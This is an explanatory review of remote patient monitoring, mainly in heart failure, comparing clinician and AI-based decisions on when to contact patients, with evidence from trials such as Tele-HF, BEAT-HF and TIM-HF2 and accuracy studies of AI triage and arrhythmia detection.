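# Whether a doctor or an AI system should decide when a patient is contacted on the basis of sensor data

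## What is decided when a sensor reading leads to a call?

Remote patient monitoring means collecting a patient's health readings outside the clinic for a care team or software to review. Health services use it for long-term conditions such as heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes. The readings come from household devices, phone apps or sensors under the skin, whether or not the patient has symptoms.

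A woman of 80 has heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. Each morning she measures her weight, blood oxygen and blood pressure at home. On Thursday the scale shows 2.3 kg more than on Monday. She feels fine, and the extra weight may be fluid or a heavier dressing gown. A nurse could call her within the hour, call her tomorrow or not call her at all. The contact decision is the choice among these three options.

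### From the scale to the treatment

In the heart failure programme described in *Patient Perspectives on Innovative Telemonitoring Enhanced Care Program for Chronic Heart Failure*, patients weigh themselves on a scale that sends each weight to a tablet by Bluetooth. An app uploads the weight, and a web application checks it in real time. If the weight looks wrong, the application alerts nurses and a call centre that the reading may need attention.

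Detection happens when software marks a reading as unusual. Our patient's 2.3 kg gain would be enough under one of the rules in the appendix of *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), which flags a gain of at least 2 kg in three days. Triage then sorts readings by urgency, for which Kim and colleagues use four levels. An emergency calls for contact within 60 minutes and an urgent reading for contact within 24 hours; these two levels make up the actionable readings. A "monitor" reading calls for review within 14 days, and any other reading requires no action.

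*Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* (Esser, Maurou and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme for about 568 older patients in which the patient or a carer completes a symptom questionnaire twice a week. An algorithm rates the answers green, orange or red. A specialist nurse phones to confirm the symptoms before anyone changes the treatment, either by adjusting the dose of a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water) under a written protocol or by sending the patient to a day hospital.

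Several people can handle an alert before anyone calls the patient. *Implementation of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring System in Home Care Nursing* describes a service in which a portal administrator sees the alert, a coordinator assigns it to a nurse, and the administrator forwards it to that nurse's phone. The administrator and the coordinator both affect how soon the patient is contacted, though it is neither's job to judge her heart condition.

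Monitoring reverses the usual order of care. Normally a patient does the first triage herself when she feels breathless, decides that it matters and rings the surgery. Under monitoring she may feel well and has not asked for help, so the caller has a reading but no complaint. *The role of phone-based triage nurses in supporting older adults with multimorbidity* (Doyle, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) followed such calls for a year among 120 people in Ireland and Belgium. The nurses weighed the conversation alongside the reading. For example, a patient with chronic lung disease might have a very low oxygen reading but talk without getting breathless.

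Patients may also take the absence of a call to mean that nothing is wrong. One participant, a woman of 66, trusted that the nurses would "ring me if they see anything wrong". A man of 70 liked having "people on the other end of the computer who won't miss it". But the nurses worked only from nine to five, Monday to Friday. When the same man's blood sugar reached 22 mmol/L one weekend, above the default alert limit of 14, he didn't get a call until Monday, though he knew he had binged. The researchers reminded participants of the nurses' hours every week through the app. Even so, a Belgian nurse reported that most patients seemed to think they should wait, when she would rather they rang their own doctor before the weekend. Uninvited calls can also put people off. A woman of 76 found them so stressful that she switched to a blood-pressure cuff that wasn't connected to the system.

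### Who or what holds the decision

Programmes divide the authority over contact in four main ways, and the labels "human-run" and "automated" do not separate them well.

In the simplest arrangement, a clinician reads every measurement. *Insights from a single centre implementation of a digitally-enabled atrial fibrillation virtual ward* (Saleh, Syan and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that comes close to this. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and a virtual ward gives hospital-level supervision to people at home. Between October 2022 and June 2023, two London hospitals enrolled 73 patients for one or two weeks each. Twice a day, the patients recorded their pulse with a phone camera and entered their symptoms. Practitioners with nursing and allied health backgrounds reviewed the dashboard twice a day and used red, amber and green levels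 to decide whom to phone and whether to change a drug, arrange an early review or send the patient to the emergency department. They also phoned when a measurement did not arrive. A cardiologist was on call to advise them. Cover ran from 8am to 8pm, and outside those hours patients with warning signs were to ring the emergency lines themselves.

Of the 73 patients, 39 had a reading or symptom that the practitioners escalated to the cardiology team. The team told nine of them to seek urgent care. Seven went into hospital with a fast heart rate, one went in with worsening heart failure, and one needed a pacemaker. The ward had no control group, so these figures cannot show how the patients would have fared without it. The phone app classified the rhythm before anyone at the hospital saw it, but a person decided whether to call the patient.

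Elsewhere, software ranks the patients and clinicians read from the top. In TIM-HF2, a German heart failure trial, patients sent in their weight, blood pressure, oxygen level, a heart tracing and a rating of how they felt every day, and rules set the order in which doctors and nurses reviewed them. The staff still went through the whole list. To find out what would happen if they stopped early, Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation in patients*, trained a neural network on the trial's data and simulated a year with 195 patients whose data had not been used in training. Reviewing only the third with the highest scores each day would have caught 95% of the heart failure hospitalisations that followed within a week. This would greatly reduce the staff's work, but about 130 patients a day would get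 no human review, and the ranking alone would determine that they were not called about that day's readings.

Other software does this openly by hiding what it classes as harmless. AccuRhythm AI works on recordings from a small heart monitor under the skin. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity in Implantable Loop Recorder Monitoring* explains that it sorts episodes into false and "true/indeterminate". The doubtful ones therefore still go to a person, but the clinician doesn't see the false ones. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a rival product, SmartECG, which labels doubtful episodes and leaves them on the screen, so the clinician can still disagree with the software.

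Software that filters out most sensor recordings or alerts before a clinic sees them makes most of the decisions about contacting patients, since a decision not to contact is still a contact decision. The clinic makes the rest. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification of Atrial High-Rate Episodes* describes a model that classifies recordings from pacemakers and defibrillators. If a clinic accepted every prediction that the model made with more than 95% confidence, the review workload in one hospital's test set would fall by 92%, and no true arrhythmia of the kind the model looked for would be missed. A review article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, cites an earlier system that cut notifications by 84%.

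The clinic chose the filter and can switch it off, so it has authority over the policy. But its staff have no authority over an individual patient's recording if none of them sees it. The software only ever decides against calling, so a log of the calls made would show that a human decided on every one. The software's share of the decisions is smaller where fewer of the incoming recordings are false, so it will not always be 92%.

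Finally, software may contact the patient directly. Medly, the heart failure program used in *Impact of Remote Titration Combined With Telemonitoring on the Optimization of Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy*, sends patients automatic instructions and alerts clinicians if it detects deterioration. When a smartwatch notifies its wearer of possible atrial fibrillation, a clinician may not know until the wearer contacts them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that these notifications lack context, so two wearers may get the same advice to talk to a healthcare provider even if one has a yearly stroke risk of 0.2% and the other more than 10%.

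### Threshold rules and AI systems

Medly follows written rules, as did the ranking in TIM-HF2, so neither is AI in the sense used here. How much authority the software has is a separate question from how it reaches its output.

A threshold rule raises an alert when a reading crosses a fixed limit. The list in Kim and colleagues' appendix is typical: systolic blood pressure above 180, oxygen below 94% (below 88% for patients with chronic obstructive lung disease), and, for heart failure patients, a gain of more than 0.9 kg in a day. Anyone can look up why such an alert fired, but the rule doesn't account for anything its author left out.

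Adjusting the limit to each patient helps only partly. Kim and colleagues also tested a statistical rule that flagged any reading more than two standard deviations from the patient's own mean over the previous 30 days. If a patient's blood pressure is always dangerously high, the mean is too, so the rule treats the next high reading as normal. With fewer than ten earlier readings, the rule returned "not an issue", which is an odd default for a new patient.

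In an AI system, the judgement comes from a trained model. Hinrichs and colleagues' network learned from past patients which combinations of readings and background risk came before a hospital stay. Kim and colleagues' Sentinel is a large language model with access to the patient's record. For each reading, it looks up diagnoses, drugs, earlier measurements, hospital visits and often clinical notes, making about ten look-ups on average before it assigns one of the four levels.

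One of their cases shows what the look-ups can add. An 87-year-old woman's scale sent a reading of 72.05 kg, above her usual range of 66.75 to 68.8 kg. She had left hospital the day before, her oxygen saturation was down to 90%, and her blood pressure was above its recent range. Sentinel rated the reading urgent. Most of the clinicians who had graded it earlier had called it no issue, though they had her weight chart and notes. Two doctors who re-examined the case agreed that it should be escalated, and one of them rated it an emergency.

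The case is a good example but weak evidence, because the authors work for AnsibleHealth, which makes Sentinel, and chose the case themselves. The two doctors could also read Sentinel's reasoning before they graded. A crude rule in the same appendix (more than 2 kg in two days, for any patient) would have flagged the weight gain that Sentinel reported, though the record added the reason to hurry.

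### Counting right and wrong decisions

Scoring any of these arrangements requires a reference standard, the judgement or later event that settles whether a reading needed action. Sensitivity is the share of readings needing action that the system flags, and specificity is the share of readings needing no action that it leaves unflagged. A nurse who receives an alert needs a different measure, the positive predictive value, to know how likely the alert is to be real. It is the share of flagged readings that need action.

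Suppose 1,000 readings come in and 10 are emergencies. The system has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which sounds excellent.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99 | 108.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 891 | 891.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

On average it catches 9.5 of the 10 emergencies and raises 99 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 9.5 / 108.5, or about 9%, so ten of every eleven alerts are false. In general, if *p* is the share of readings that need action,

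positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, false alarms, the right-hand term of the denominator, far outnumber true ones. Even perfect sensitivity would leave the predictive value near 9%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would lift it to about 49%. Overall accuracy is uninformative here, since a system that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

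The same tool can therefore have very different predictive values in two settings. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* reports a program that confirmed 509 of 516 truly abnormal heart recordings (98.6% sensitivity) and cleared 215 of 283 false ones (76.0% specificity). Excluding recordings that were only artefact, its predictive value was 88%, because the implanted monitor had already picked out suspicious episodes and most of them were genuine. If only 1 reading in 100 needed action, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of 4%.

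Real home monitoring is closer to the second situation. In the TIM-HF2 data, only 0.6 to 0.7% of patient-days were followed by a heart failure hospitalisation within seven days. Averaged over the whole range of sensitivity, the neural network's predictive value was about 6%, compared with about 2% for the trial's rules. The network was clearly better, but most of its warnings would still not have been followed by such a hospitalisation within seven days.

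How accurate a system appears also depends on the reference it is scored against. Kim and colleagues scored Sentinel against the majority vote of three clinicians, so any disagreement counted as an error, either overtriage if the system rated the reading as more urgent than they did or undertriage if it rated it as less urgent. Hinrichs and colleagues used what happened to patients afterwards, which is harder to dispute, but a team was monitoring and treating every patient in their data. If a nurse called because a patient's weight was rising, changed the diuretic and kept the patient out of hospital, the data show no hospitalisation, and the reading that prompted the call counts as one that did not require a call.

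## Does contacting patients on the strength of sensor data help them?

Hospital records alone can't show whether calls help, because they don't include the stays that calls prevented. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning patients to monitoring or usual care by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the monitoring.

This question has to be answered before choosing between doctors and AI systems, because selecting the right patients to call won't help them if the calls themselves don't help.

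Most of the large trials described here were in patients with heart failure. Each compared a whole programme of devices, staff and phone calls with usual care, and none compared a doctor's contact decisions with an AI system's.

### Tele-HF and BEAT-HF

A Cochrane review, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that telemonitoring cut deaths among people with heart failure by 44%, although many of the studies were small and their quality varied. *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) then reported a much less encouraging result from a trial called Tele-HF. The trial enrolled 1,653 people at 33 American cardiology practices, all of whom had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous 30 days.

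Half of the patients were asked to call an automated phone line every day and answer questions about their symptoms and weight. *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure* explains that they entered their weight themselves on the phone's keypad. A coordinator at the practice reviewed the data every weekday except holidays. Certain answers flagged a patient, and the protocol required the practice to contact every flagged patient and document what it had done.

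Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or gone back into hospital, compared with 51.5% of the others. There were 92 deaths with monitoring and 94 without. Chaudhry and colleagues divided the patients by age, sex, race, heart function and severity of symptoms, and found no group that benefited. Practices that had enrolled 100 or more patients did no better than the rest. However, 14% of the monitored patients never rang the line, and by the last week only 55% of those who had started were ringing at least three times a week.

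Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, tried to fix several of these problems in the BEAT-HF trial. They enrolled 1,437 heart failure patients aged 50 or over at six academic medical centres in California. A nurse taught each patient about heart failure before discharge. Scales and blood-pressure monitors then sent readings automatically, and nurses in a central call centre checked them daily and phoned any patient whose reading crossed a preset limit. The call-centre nurses were also due to make nine coaching calls to each patient over six months.

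If the symptoms worried the nurse, she encouraged the patient to contact their own doctor and notified the doctor herself. In serious cases she told the patient to ring for an ambulance or go to an emergency department.

After 180 days, 50.8% of the monitored patients had been readmitted, compared with 49.2% under usual care. Fewer monitored patients died in the first 30 days (24 versus 39), but Ong and colleagues attribute this difference to deaths in hospital after randomisation, which home monitoring is unlikely to have prevented. They also report better quality of life at six months among the patients who answered a survey, which they say needs confirmation.

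### TIM-HF2

The German trial whose data Hinrichs and colleagues later used to train their neural network had a better result. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*, randomised 1,571 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure in the past year and did not have major depression. Doctors and specialist nurses at a centre in Berlin looked after the monitored half of the patients around the clock. They could change a patient's drugs, ask a local doctor to examine the patient or arrange a hospital admission. If a day's readings did not arrive, staff contacted the patient within 24 hours.

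Over about a year, 61 of 765 monitored patients died, compared with 89 of 773 under usual care, or about one fewer death for every 28 patients monitored. The death rate was an estimated 30% lower with monitoring (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 50%.

The trial's main measure was the share of days lost to death or to unplanned hospital stays for heart and circulatory disease. Monitored patients lost 17.8 days a year, and the others lost 24.2. Koehler and colleagues calculate that monitoring five patients for a year would give them, in total, one extra month alive and out of hospital.

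| Trial | Who reviewed the readings | When | What they could do | Result, monitored v usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Coordinators at cardiology practices | Weekdays | Contact the patient; the practice's cardiologists could change treatment | Death or readmission in 180 days: 52.3% v 51.5% |
| BEAT-HF | Nurses in a call centre | Daily | Phone the patient, notify the doctor, advise emergency care | Readmission in 180 days: 50.8% v 49.2% |
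| TIM-HF2 | Doctors and nurses in a telemedical centre | Day and night | Change drugs, request an examination, admit to hospital | Deaths in about a year: 61 v 89 |

The TIM-HF2 result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When the researchers counted deaths for all the analysed patients up to day 393, the hazard ratio was 0.74, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.02, which just includes no effect. They also left out 31 people assigned to monitoring, 25 of them because monitoring never started, but only two assigned to usual care. These exclusions are few for a trial of this size, but they could affect the result because the groups differed by only 28 deaths. Patients and investigators also knew who was being monitored, although the committee that classified the deaths and hospital stays did not.

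NIHR Evidence's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, an appraisal from Britain's public funder of health research, calls the results persuasive. But it says that the paper describes usual care in too little detail to be sure how the findings would apply in the UK, and that the service is likely to be expensive.

### What was different about TIM-HF2

None of the three trials randomised patients to a fast or slow response, or to staff who could or could not prescribe. Every explanation of why TIM-HF2 succeeded therefore comes from comparing programmes that differed in several ways.

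BEAT-HF partly tested some of the explanations for Tele-HF's failure. Chaudhry and colleagues had suggested that education and more contact with clinicians might have helped. BEAT-HF added both, along with automatic transmission, and readmissions still didn't fall. But patients' use of the equipment was again poor, with only 55% of those assigned to monitoring sending data on more than half of the first 30 days. BEAT-HF was therefore a weak test of what the package could do if people used it.

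In TIM-HF2, 97% of monitored patients sent data on at least 70% of the days. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* cites a later analysis of BEAT-HF as evidence that patients' compliance strongly influences their outcomes. But patients who are getting worse may stop weighing themselves, so the missing readings could be a result of the decline rather than its cause.

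The most useful comparison is TIM-HF, an earlier trial by the German group. According to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, it ran from 2008 to 2010 with the same kind of centre, where heart failure specialists were available at all hours and received several kinds of measurement. Ong and colleagues describe adherence as high, meaning that patients reliably sent their readings. Yet the trial didn't reduce deaths, so these features are evidently not enough.

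TIM-HF accepted people with a hospital stay in the previous two years. The researchers saw signs of benefit among those who had been admitted more recently and did not have major depression, and they designed TIM-HF2 around that group. Koehler and colleagues say they planned this subgroup analysis in advance, but *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* calls it post hoc. The distinction matters because anyone who searches enough subgroups after a trial will find one that appears to benefit.

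TIM-HF2 is reassuring on that point because the benefit appeared again in new patients. But it didn't test monitoring in the people it excluded, so it can't show that choosing different patients made the difference. The centre had also changed its methods, using a blood test every three months to help sort patients into high and low risk. The choice of patients also explains little about the American trials, whose patients had left hospital even more recently and were sicker. In BEAT-HF, 16% of the usual-care group died within six months, compared with 12% within a year in TIM-HF2. Perhaps patients can be too ill for this kind of monitoring to help, but none of the trials tested that.

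**The authority to change drugs.** Koehler and colleagues think that a substantial part of the benefit came from raising the doses of recommended drugs and adjusting diuretics in time. This is plausible, but they present it as their opinion, and one of their measurements gives it little support. NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, fell by 25% in the monitored group and 19% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

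BEAT-HF fits the explanation well, because its nurses had to go through doctors outside the programme. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* points out that few of the patients were on full drug treatment. Only 19% took an aldosterone antagonist, a standard heart failure drug, compared with 55% in TIM-HF2, so a prescriber would have had many changes to make. Tele-HF fits badly, because the patients' own cardiologists dealt with the flags and did adjust drugs.

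The French study *Benefits of Interventional Telemonitoring on Survival and Unplanned Hospitalization* comes closer to the question but can't answer it. It compares patients from a trial of non-medical telemonitoring, held between 2013 and 2016, with patients from a national programme of interventional telemedicine that began in 2018. Because the years and entry criteria differ, a better outcome in the later programme may not be due to its doctors' power to intervene.

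The trials differed in how quickly staff could respond. A problem that appeared on a Friday evening in Tele-HF might wait until Monday, whereas in TIM-HF2 a doctor was always on duty. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of others) in which mortality was lowest in programmes where staff acted within a day of a change in vital signs. The fast programmes probably had other advantages, so the lower mortality may not be due to speed alone.

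In TIM-HF2, patients' devices sent readings once a day at a fixed time, so night cover can't have made much difference to how quickly staff saw a routine reading. Patients also had a mobile phone for reaching the centre in an emergency. Some of the benefit may have come from calls patients made because they felt ill, and the results can't show how much came from those calls and how much from calls staff made because of a reading.

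Ong and colleagues suggest that changes in weight and symptoms may not give enough warning, because weight is a poor guide to the pressure inside the heart. TIM-HF2 measured blood oxygen and took a heart tracing, as well as the usual weight and blood pressure. But its predecessor had also combined several measurements, so better signals are at most part of the explanation.

Kim and colleagues, whose company makes the triage agent Sentinel, say that the earlier trials failed because staff received more data than they could handle. They propose that an AI agent could supply TIM-HF2's kind of monitoring cheaply. They inferred their explanation of the failures years later, and the numbers in the original papers don't obviously support it.

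In Tele-HF, 826 monitored patients generated 29,163 flags, about 35 each over six months. The average practice, with 25 monitored patients, would have had about seven flags per weekday if it had followed them all at the same time. The real number was presumably lower, since enrolment was spread over 2006 to 2009, though busy practices would have had more. In BEAT-HF, 18,531 readings crossed a limit over roughly two and a half years, about 20 a day for the whole call centre. Flags at these rates can still waste time and wear people out, but neither trial tested whether they did.

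Kim and colleagues also write that Tele-HF had no set procedure linking signals to responses. Tele-HF had no treatment protocol, but it required contact after every flag. Every two or three weeks, staff at Yale followed up with practices that hadn't documented what they did.

The trials also look more different than they are because they measured different things. Tele-HF counted patients who died or were readmitted, and BEAT-HF counted readmissions. A good call can lead to an admission if the nurse learns that the patient is in trouble and sends her to hospital. Koehler and colleagues expected this and counted days instead of admissions, reasoning that earlier admissions would at least be shorter.

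If TIM-HF2 had counted the patients who died or had an unplanned cardiovascular admission, it would have reported 35% with remote monitoring and 38% with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BEAT-HF's adjusted hazard ratio for death at 180 days was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13), which is compatible both with no effect and with the 0.70 in TIM-HF2.

The package tested in TIM-HF2, taken as a whole, probably prolonged life in the patients it was designed for. There is no such evidence for using the scales without the doctors, or for an AI system that reads the data just as well but sends its alerts to someone who can't act on them. Kim and colleagues note that the benefit had gone within a year of the programme's end, which suggests that patients needed the continuing attention.

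### Sensors inside the body

Measuring pressure in the pulmonary artery, the vessel from the heart to the lungs, should work better than measuring weight, because the pressure can rise before the patient gains weight or feels breathless. This gives a doctor more time to act. Koehler and colleagues summarise an earlier trial in which doctors managed patients according to this pressure. These patients had significantly fewer readmissions for heart failure than patients under usual care.

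Other trials used devices that patients already had for their heart rhythm. *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* describes IN-TIME, a 2014 trial of 664 heart failure patients with implanted defibrillators. The devices sent data automatically every day. A central unit checked the data for agreed events and emailed the patient's clinic, where a doctor decided whether to call. The unit forwarded about four transmissions per patient per year, and the clinics contacted 71% of the monitored patients at least once.

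In the IN-TIME trial, fewer monitored patients deteriorated over the year, on a score that combined death, heart failure admission, worsening symptoms and the patient's own assessment. According to Koehler and colleagues, monitoring also reduced deaths. The doctors had no strict treatment protocol, which is evidence against the view that success depends on one. They did have a standard telephone interview, so each call began with questions about how the patient was.

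A larger trial of a single signal was less successful. In this 2016 study, 1,002 patients had implanted devices that estimated how much fluid had collected in the chest. When the estimate crossed a limit, the device texted the doctor, and the doctor's team phoned the patient within two working days. *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring* (Iqbal, Lam and colleagues, 2021) combines this study with a Japanese home-monitoring trial of 181 patients. The hazard ratio for admission to hospital was 0.92, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.07, so the two trials together don't show a benefit.

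The fluid trial differed from IN-TIME in both the signal and the response, and either difference could explain its weaker result. An early warning is also less useful if the call may come two working days later.

### What the pooled studies show

Iqbal and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of sensor alerts, covering heart failure, lung disease, cancer and other conditions. They conclude in the abstract that alerts can "considerably reduce hospitalisation" for certain groups, but their results are much less clear. One way of pooling the data gave a 9.6% fall in admissions, but two others, weighted mean differences and hazard ratios, showed no significant change. The pooled hazard ratio for death was 0.89, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.01, and emergency department visits did not fall.

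Twelve of the 33 studies were not randomised, and several of those compared the same patients before and after they joined a programme. Such comparisons make monitoring look more effective than it is, because people tend to join after a period of poor health, often a hospital stay, and many would have had fewer admissions in the following months even without monitoring.

A newer review, *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* (2025), covers only randomised trials and still gives no clear answer. Across 32 trials with 13,294 patients, the effects on deaths and heart failure readmissions were inconsistent, and the trend for readmissions overall was neutral. One would expect such results if monitoring helps in some programmes but not in others. The average is a poor guide for a clinic whose staff answer alerts much faster or much more slowly than staff in the typical trial.

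### A reading or a question

All these trials tested monitoring as a whole, and most of the programmes collected symptoms along with readings, so they can't show what the sensor added to asking patients how they felt. The COVID Watch trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, tested what a sensor added. About 2,000 people at home with COVID-19 received automated texts twice a day asking about their breathing, and nurses rang those who needed it. Half also got a pulse oximeter, a fingertip device that measures blood oxygen, and reported its readings.

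The oximeter made no detectable difference to the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next month. There was good reason to expect a benefit, since COVID-19 can lower a patient's oxygen before she feels breathless. But nearly all patients in both groups spent almost the whole month at home, which left little room for improvement, and the average could have hidden a small benefit for the few who became seriously ill.

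The trial is evidence against assuming that a sensor improves on promptly calling patients who report feeling worse. It isn't evidence against the calls themselves, because patients in both groups could get one from a nurse. The case for sensors should be stronger in heart failure, where fluid can build up for days before the patient notices, but proving it would take a trial of the same design, in which all patients have the same questions and the same nurses and only half have the device.

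## Who judges the readings more accurately, clinicians or AI?

Accuracy is easiest to measure in heart rhythm monitoring, because cardiologists can study a recorded run of abnormal beats afterwards and usually agree on what it was. Everyone can see a blood pressure of 172/117, but people disagree about whether to ring the patient within the hour or look again in two weeks.

Researchers have compared AI systems with people on both tasks. The evidence for AI is stronger for judging heart rhythm, though the people in the largest comparison weren't doctors.

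### Heart rhythm

An ambulatory electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity for days or weeks while the patient goes about normal life. A monitoring technician usually reviews the recording and picks out the episodes a doctor should see. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model called DeepRhythmAI could do this alone, so that no person would look at the rest of the recording.

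The study used recordings from 14,606 patients in the United States who wore a monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. As part of normal care, 167 certified technicians had already read these recordings. Older software marked and grouped the heartbeats, and the technicians checked every event it detected and the moments when a patient had reported a symptom. DeepRhythmAI then analysed the same raw signals, none of which its developers had used to train it.

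The recordings covered 211,010 days, far too much for cardiologists to read, so a program searched them in random order for abnormal rhythms that the AI model, the technician or both had marked, and cut out 34-second strips. Seventeen panels of three experts, most of them cardiologists, labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing what the AI model or the technicians had decided.

The main comparison covered five "critical" arrhythmias. Three are fast rhythms: ventricular tachycardia, which starts in the heart's lower chambers, and atrial fibrillation and supraventricular tachycardia, which start higher up. The other two are long pauses and complete heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers don't reach the lower ones.

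| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity, AI | Sensitivity, technicians | Positive predictive value, AI | Positive predictive value, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
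| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| All critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The AI model missed 3.2 findings per 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed 44.3. A finding counted as missed only if the model or technician overlooked every episode of that arrhythmia in the patient's recording. The AI model also raised more false alarms, about one in every 6 recordings (12 per 1,000 days of recording), compared with about one in every 14 (5 per 1,000 days) for the technicians.

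The AI model's higher sensitivity could simply come from flagging more episodes, but that doesn't explain the result for supraventricular tachycardia, where it found far more true cases than the technicians and its detections were at least as likely to be real. In ventricular tachycardia, however, nearly three quarters of its detections were false. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 43 for that arrhythmia, compared with 66 for the technicians. Across all the critical arrhythmias, the F1 scores were almost the same (83 for the AI model and 82 for the technicians).

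F1 gives equal weight to false detections and missed episodes, which have very different consequences. A doctor can dismiss a false detection on review, but can't catch an episode that nobody selected for review. The AI model's errors are therefore preferable for this job, provided that doctors have time to review the extra strips.

#### Technicians and doctors

In this study, cardiologists provided the answers used to judge DeepRhythmAI and the technicians, and were not tested themselves. The result therefore shows that DeepRhythmAI found more than technicians working through long recordings in paid hours, but not how a cardiologist would have done with the same two weeks of heartbeats. For a clinic that already relies on technicians, the comparison with technicians is still the useful one.

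Some of the technicians' misses may be due to their older software. Johnson and colleagues also suggest time pressure and the limits of human memory. If tiredness is the problem, the gap should widen in longer recordings, and it apparently did. The technicians were 7.8 times as likely as the AI model to miss a critical arrhythmia in recordings of one or two days, and 17.9 times as likely in those of eight days or more. But the confidence interval for the first figure is 3.1 to 19.8, which includes 17.9, so the trend could be due to chance.

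The study's design had biases in both directions. The technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which the AI model didn't. But the panels saw marks showing where the AI model had located each heartbeat, which could have biased them towards its reading. The researchers checked this for the findings that technicians had missed, and 98% of the marks coincided with those of the older software.

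No panel reviewed the arrhythmias that both readers missed, so both sensitivity estimates are probably too high, although this can't change which reader's is higher. Medicalgorithmics makes the recorder and the AI model, and its employees took part in the research, but the steering group met without them. Other devices and AI models would need their own tests.

AI has a smaller advantage in direct comparisons with cardiologists. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a neural network, trained on 91,232 recordings, that reached an F1 score of 0.837 against a committee's consensus, while individual cardiologists averaged 0.780. The review treats this as matching the cardiologists, since the scores come without confidence intervals and from the developers' own test set. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a screening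 trial in which the company iRhythm used a network with the same test scores, but its technicians still classified the findings before any report went out.

Interpreting a reading accurately does not settle when to contact the patient. A panel can establish that a patient had twelve seconds of ventricular tachycardia, but someone must still use the patient's history and treatment to judge how soon to call. For blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings, the only task is to make that judgement.

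### How the Sentinel study worked

Kim and colleagues tested their triage agent on 500 readings from 340 patients in their company's programme. The readings came from a single 24-hour period on a weekday in 2026, and 228 were of blood pressure, 195 of blood oxygen and 77 of weight. The patients' average age was 70, and about a third had heart failure.

Sentinel uses Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. The model can call 21 software tools, most of which fetch a particular part of the patient's record. It used five of them for every reading and the others only for some, such as clinical notes, which it opened for 54% of readings. The researchers hid anything added to the record after each reading, so Sentinel had no access to what happened next.

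Three doctors and three nurse practitioners graded the same readings on the same four levels of urgency, without seeing Sentinel's ratings. Each reading went to three of the six clinicians, and the level that at least two of them chose became the reference standard. For 33 readings, each clinician chose a different level, so the researchers left these out and scored Sentinel on the other 467.

| Clinicians' majority | Readings | Sentinel chose the same level | Share of Sentinel's ratings at this level that matched |
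|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 24 | 23 (95.8%) | 41.1% |
| Urgent | 80 | 45 (56.3%) | 51.1% |
| Monitor | 121 | 53 (43.8%) | 57.0% |
| Not an issue | 242 | 203 (83.9%) | 88.3% |

Sentinel was good at recognising the most serious and most harmless readings, but much less reliable for those in between. It matched the exact level for 69.4% of readings, while answering "not an issue" every time would have matched 51.8%.

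The contact decision depends mostly on whether a reading is actionable, meaning emergency or urgent. Sentinel flagged 92 of the 104 actionable readings, a sensitivity of 88.5%. It did not flag 311 of the other 363, a specificity of 85.7%. It rated 56 readings as emergencies, and a majority of the clinicians agreed on 23 of them.

The researchers also tried a set of threshold rules on the same readings. The rules missed only two actionable readings to Sentinel's 12, but raised 148 false alarms to Sentinel's 52. Kim and colleagues conclude that Sentinel had the better balance. That is fair if staff time is scarce, but a clinic that cared only about missing as few actionable readings as possible would choose the rules.

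The rules were also easy to beat on false alarms. One of them made any systolic blood pressure above 140 urgent, which is a very low threshold for contacting an older patient with long-standing high blood pressure. More sensible limits might have narrowed the gap, though they would probably have led to a few more misses.

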